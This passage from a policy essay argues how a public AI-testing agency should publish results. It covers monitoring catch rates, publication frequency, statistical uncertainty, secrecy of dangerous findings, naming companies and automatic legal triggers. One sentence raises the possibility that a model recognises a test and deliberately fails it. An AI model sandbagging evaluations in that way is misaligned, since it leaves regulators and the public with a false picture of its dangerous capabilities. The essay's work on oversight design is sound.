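The confidential version would show that developers A, B, C and D caught 47, 45, 41 and 31 of their 50 attempts. Publishing only the average would have hidden D's poor result. Readers can see the weakest result from the range without being told which company it belongs to, although an outsider guessing at random would still have a one-in-four chance of picking D. The regulator would need the names immediately.

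The result for D is also fairly uncertain, because 31 successes in 50 attempts give a 95% interval of about 48% to 74%. The agency should test D again before anyone treats 62% as a precise measure of its monitoring.

### How often to publish

If a measure doubles every D months, it grows over t months by a factor of:

**2^(t ÷ D)**

Recent estimates put the doubling time for hacking and software tasks at about four months. At that pace, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of eight (2^(12 ÷ 4)), and a three-month-old figure by a factor of about 1.7 (2^(3 ÷ 4)).

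A report's figures are already out of date on publication day, because checking and writing take time. Suppose an annual report takes three months to prepare and tracks a measure that doubles about every four months. Its newest figures will be three months old when it appears and 15 months old just before the next edition, by which time the measure will have grown about 13-fold. If the report were quarterly and took one month to prepare, its newest figures would never be more than four months old, and the measure would have at most doubled since then.

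| Release | Assumed preparation time | Age of the newest figures in use | Growth since measurement, if doubling takes four months | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | Three months | 3 to 15 months | 1.7 to 13 times | Long trends and conflicting evidence |
| Quarterly | One month | 1 to 4 months | 1.2 to 2 times | Test results, compute, automation and incidents |
| Event-driven | One week | About a week at first | Almost none at first | New dangers, serious incidents and major errors |

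Bengio, Clare and Prunkl found an annual schedule too slow for the *International AI Safety Report*. Nine months after the first edition, their article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* announced an interim update. A second update followed in November 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025).

The next full edition also became outdated quickly. Antena 3 reports that the edition assumed the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months, and projected that AI could handle tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. In July the UN panel put the doubling time at four to seven months. With a doubling time of four months, AI would reach those milestones much earlier.

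If the agency publishes often, the change between consecutive reports may be too small to distinguish from measurement error. Suppose each estimate's 95% interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, which is narrower than METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6. If the errors in two estimates are independent, the interval for the change between them extends by a factor of about 2.7 in each direction. A quarterly rise of 1.7 times would then have an interval from 0.6 to 4.5, so the agency could not rule out a fall. An eightfold rise over a year would have an interval from about three to 21 and would be clear evidence of progress. Reusing the same tasks would cancel some of the error, but the agency should still base statements about trends on several quarters of data.

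Quarterly publication also uses staff time that could go into testing. ARI proposes quarterly filings on research automation but only an annual public report. This would take less staff time, but officials could know about a change for most of a year before the public did.

A reasonable compromise is for the agency to publish a short set of figures each quarter, on fixed dates, and a longer annual report that weighs the evidence. It should also issue a notice whenever an event meets written criteria, such as confirmation that an AI system has become able to break into defended networks without help. Without such criteria, officials could release good news at once and leave bad news for the next scheduled issue.

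Each quarterly issue should also forecast some of the next issue's results. Models break capability records so often that readers learn little from a new one, but a result far outside the forecast shows that the experts were wrong about the pace. For example, models solved the UK institute's hardest cyber range within months, sooner than the institute expected.

### Dangerous details and trade secrets

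Some findings could help a criminal. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report whether a model can identify the most hazardous and accessible biological agents or help somebody make one. The public report could state that a model had passed a test of these abilities at expert level, but it should not name the agent or describe the step where the model helped most.

If the developer can fix the weakness, the agency should normally wait before naming the model. The delay needs a limit, perhaps 90 days, or a slow fix could keep the finding secret indefinitely. Open-weight models may have no effective fix, since their producers, as the UN panel points out, cannot monitor use or intervene after people download the models. Even then, a short delay could give hospitals or suppliers of laboratory materials time to prepare.

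Kolt and colleagues propose protecting trade secrets by sending different information to different recipients, including different government agencies. A cybersecurity agency might receive hacking results that a health agency did not need. Competitors would learn about a dangerous incident but not how the developer had trained the model. They acknowledge that information is sometimes hard to divide this way, since a technique for making a model follow instructions can be both a safety measure and a commercial advantage.

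Under the same proposal, only developers that shared information would receive information from others. This gives companies a reason to take part, but it could leave a new developer unaware of a serious danger. A better rule would reserve detailed technical reports for participants and send urgent warnings to everyone at risk.

Companies have a weaker claim to secrecy over how customers use AI. Stein and colleagues note that usage figures by industry could reveal gaps in the market to competitors, but they also suggest that limited publication might encourage useful competition. The agency should require a company that wants a figure kept secret to explain the likely harm. It should also review these claims regularly, because developers replace their models so quickly that a secret worth protecting now may have little value within a year.

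### Naming companies

Kolt and colleagues suggest removing company names from some reports that go to other developers and outside experts, while letting trusted officials see the names. They acknowledge that readers can sometimes still identify a company from the tests it ran.

The agency should name released models, because people who can buy or use a model have a strong interest in knowing how it performed. Developers should first get a brief chance to correct factual errors. The agency can normally keep unreleased models anonymous. If an unreleased model attacks somebody else's systems, however, the victim should immediately learn whose model it was, and the public should learn soon afterwards.

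Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage developers from testing thoroughly, which gives the agency another reason to run its own tests. They also suggest legal protection for companies that report, whereas ARI would give developers no immunity for complying with its proposed rules. As a compromise, the law could bar claimants from using a report as evidence against the company that made it, but let them prove the same facts from other records. Companies could then report honestly and still be held responsible for any harm they caused.

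### Effects on markets and competition

To limit unfair trading, the agency can publish after markets close, as the Federal Reserve does with its stress tests. It should give each company only its own results in advance, ban anyone with early access from trading, and log every change a company requests.

A harder problem is that the report might encourage a race. If it showed that unreleased American models were far ahead of public ones, rivals might spend more to catch up. An estimate that Chinese models were only four months behind could lead American politicians to demand less testing. Governments and companies already make such claims, often on worse evidence, so silence from the agency would not end the race. But the agency can avoid adding to it by giving only a broad range for the gap between unreleased and public models, and by leaving out the techniques that produced the gap.

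Publication can also improve safety. Kolt and colleagues argue that mandatory reporting of safety results could discourage developers from rushing. The agency should publish safeguard results beside capability scores, because a table of capability scores alone would reward companies with official recognition for building the most powerful model.

### Public alarm

Alarming findings may be accurate. The National reported that Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN panel, summarised its conclusions by saying that "the pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed". A public agency should not soften such conclusions to keep people calm, because a later disaster would make its other reports hard to believe.

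The agency can reduce needless alarm by explaining what a result means outside the test. If a model breaks into a simulated network, readers need to know whether human defenders were present and what organisations should do now. The agency should also give equal prominence to corrections that make the danger look smaller. Otherwise, people may ignore its warnings or assume that every new report means there is an emergency.

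### Should a result trigger a set response?

Fixed triggers make it harder for officials to ignore an inconvenient result or punish a company they dislike. ARI would require each developer to state in its safety framework which test results oblige it to act, when it must notify the government, and under what conditions it must stop development or release. The developer would then have to follow rules it had published before it knew the result.

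A test can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold by chance. Suppose a law automatically banned any model that broke into a test network in at least half of its attempts. If the test consisted of 20 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 45% would be banned about 41% of the time, while a more dangerous model with a true rate of 60% would avoid the ban about 13% of the time.

With 200 attempts, the first error would happen about 9% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the UK institute's range cost $168, and at that price 200 attempts would cost only roughly $34,000. But more attempts would not help if the model recognised the test and deliberately failed.

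The first automatic response should therefore be for the agency to run another test within weeks, rather than wait for the next quarterly issue. The specimen report could set out responses like these.

| Result | Automatic step | Decision left to officials |
|---|---|---|
| A score crosses a published line | The agency repeats the test with more attempts within 14 days | Whether to ask for temporary precautions |
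| The repeat confirms the result | The regulator receives the findings, and the developer must reply within 30 days | Whether to order stronger safeguards |
| The evidence suggests imminent severe harm | The agency alerts the official with emergency powers the same day | Whether to halt the model |

ARI's plan would let a senior official halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This would allow a quick response to a dangerous result without letting a test score alone keep a model off the market.

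ARI also suggests that when people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should stop further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. That goes too far without a deadline and a minimum standard of evidence, because a regulator could block a model just by continuing to disagree. For ordinary disputes, the regulator should have to decide within a fixed period and publish its reasons, including when it decides to do nothing.
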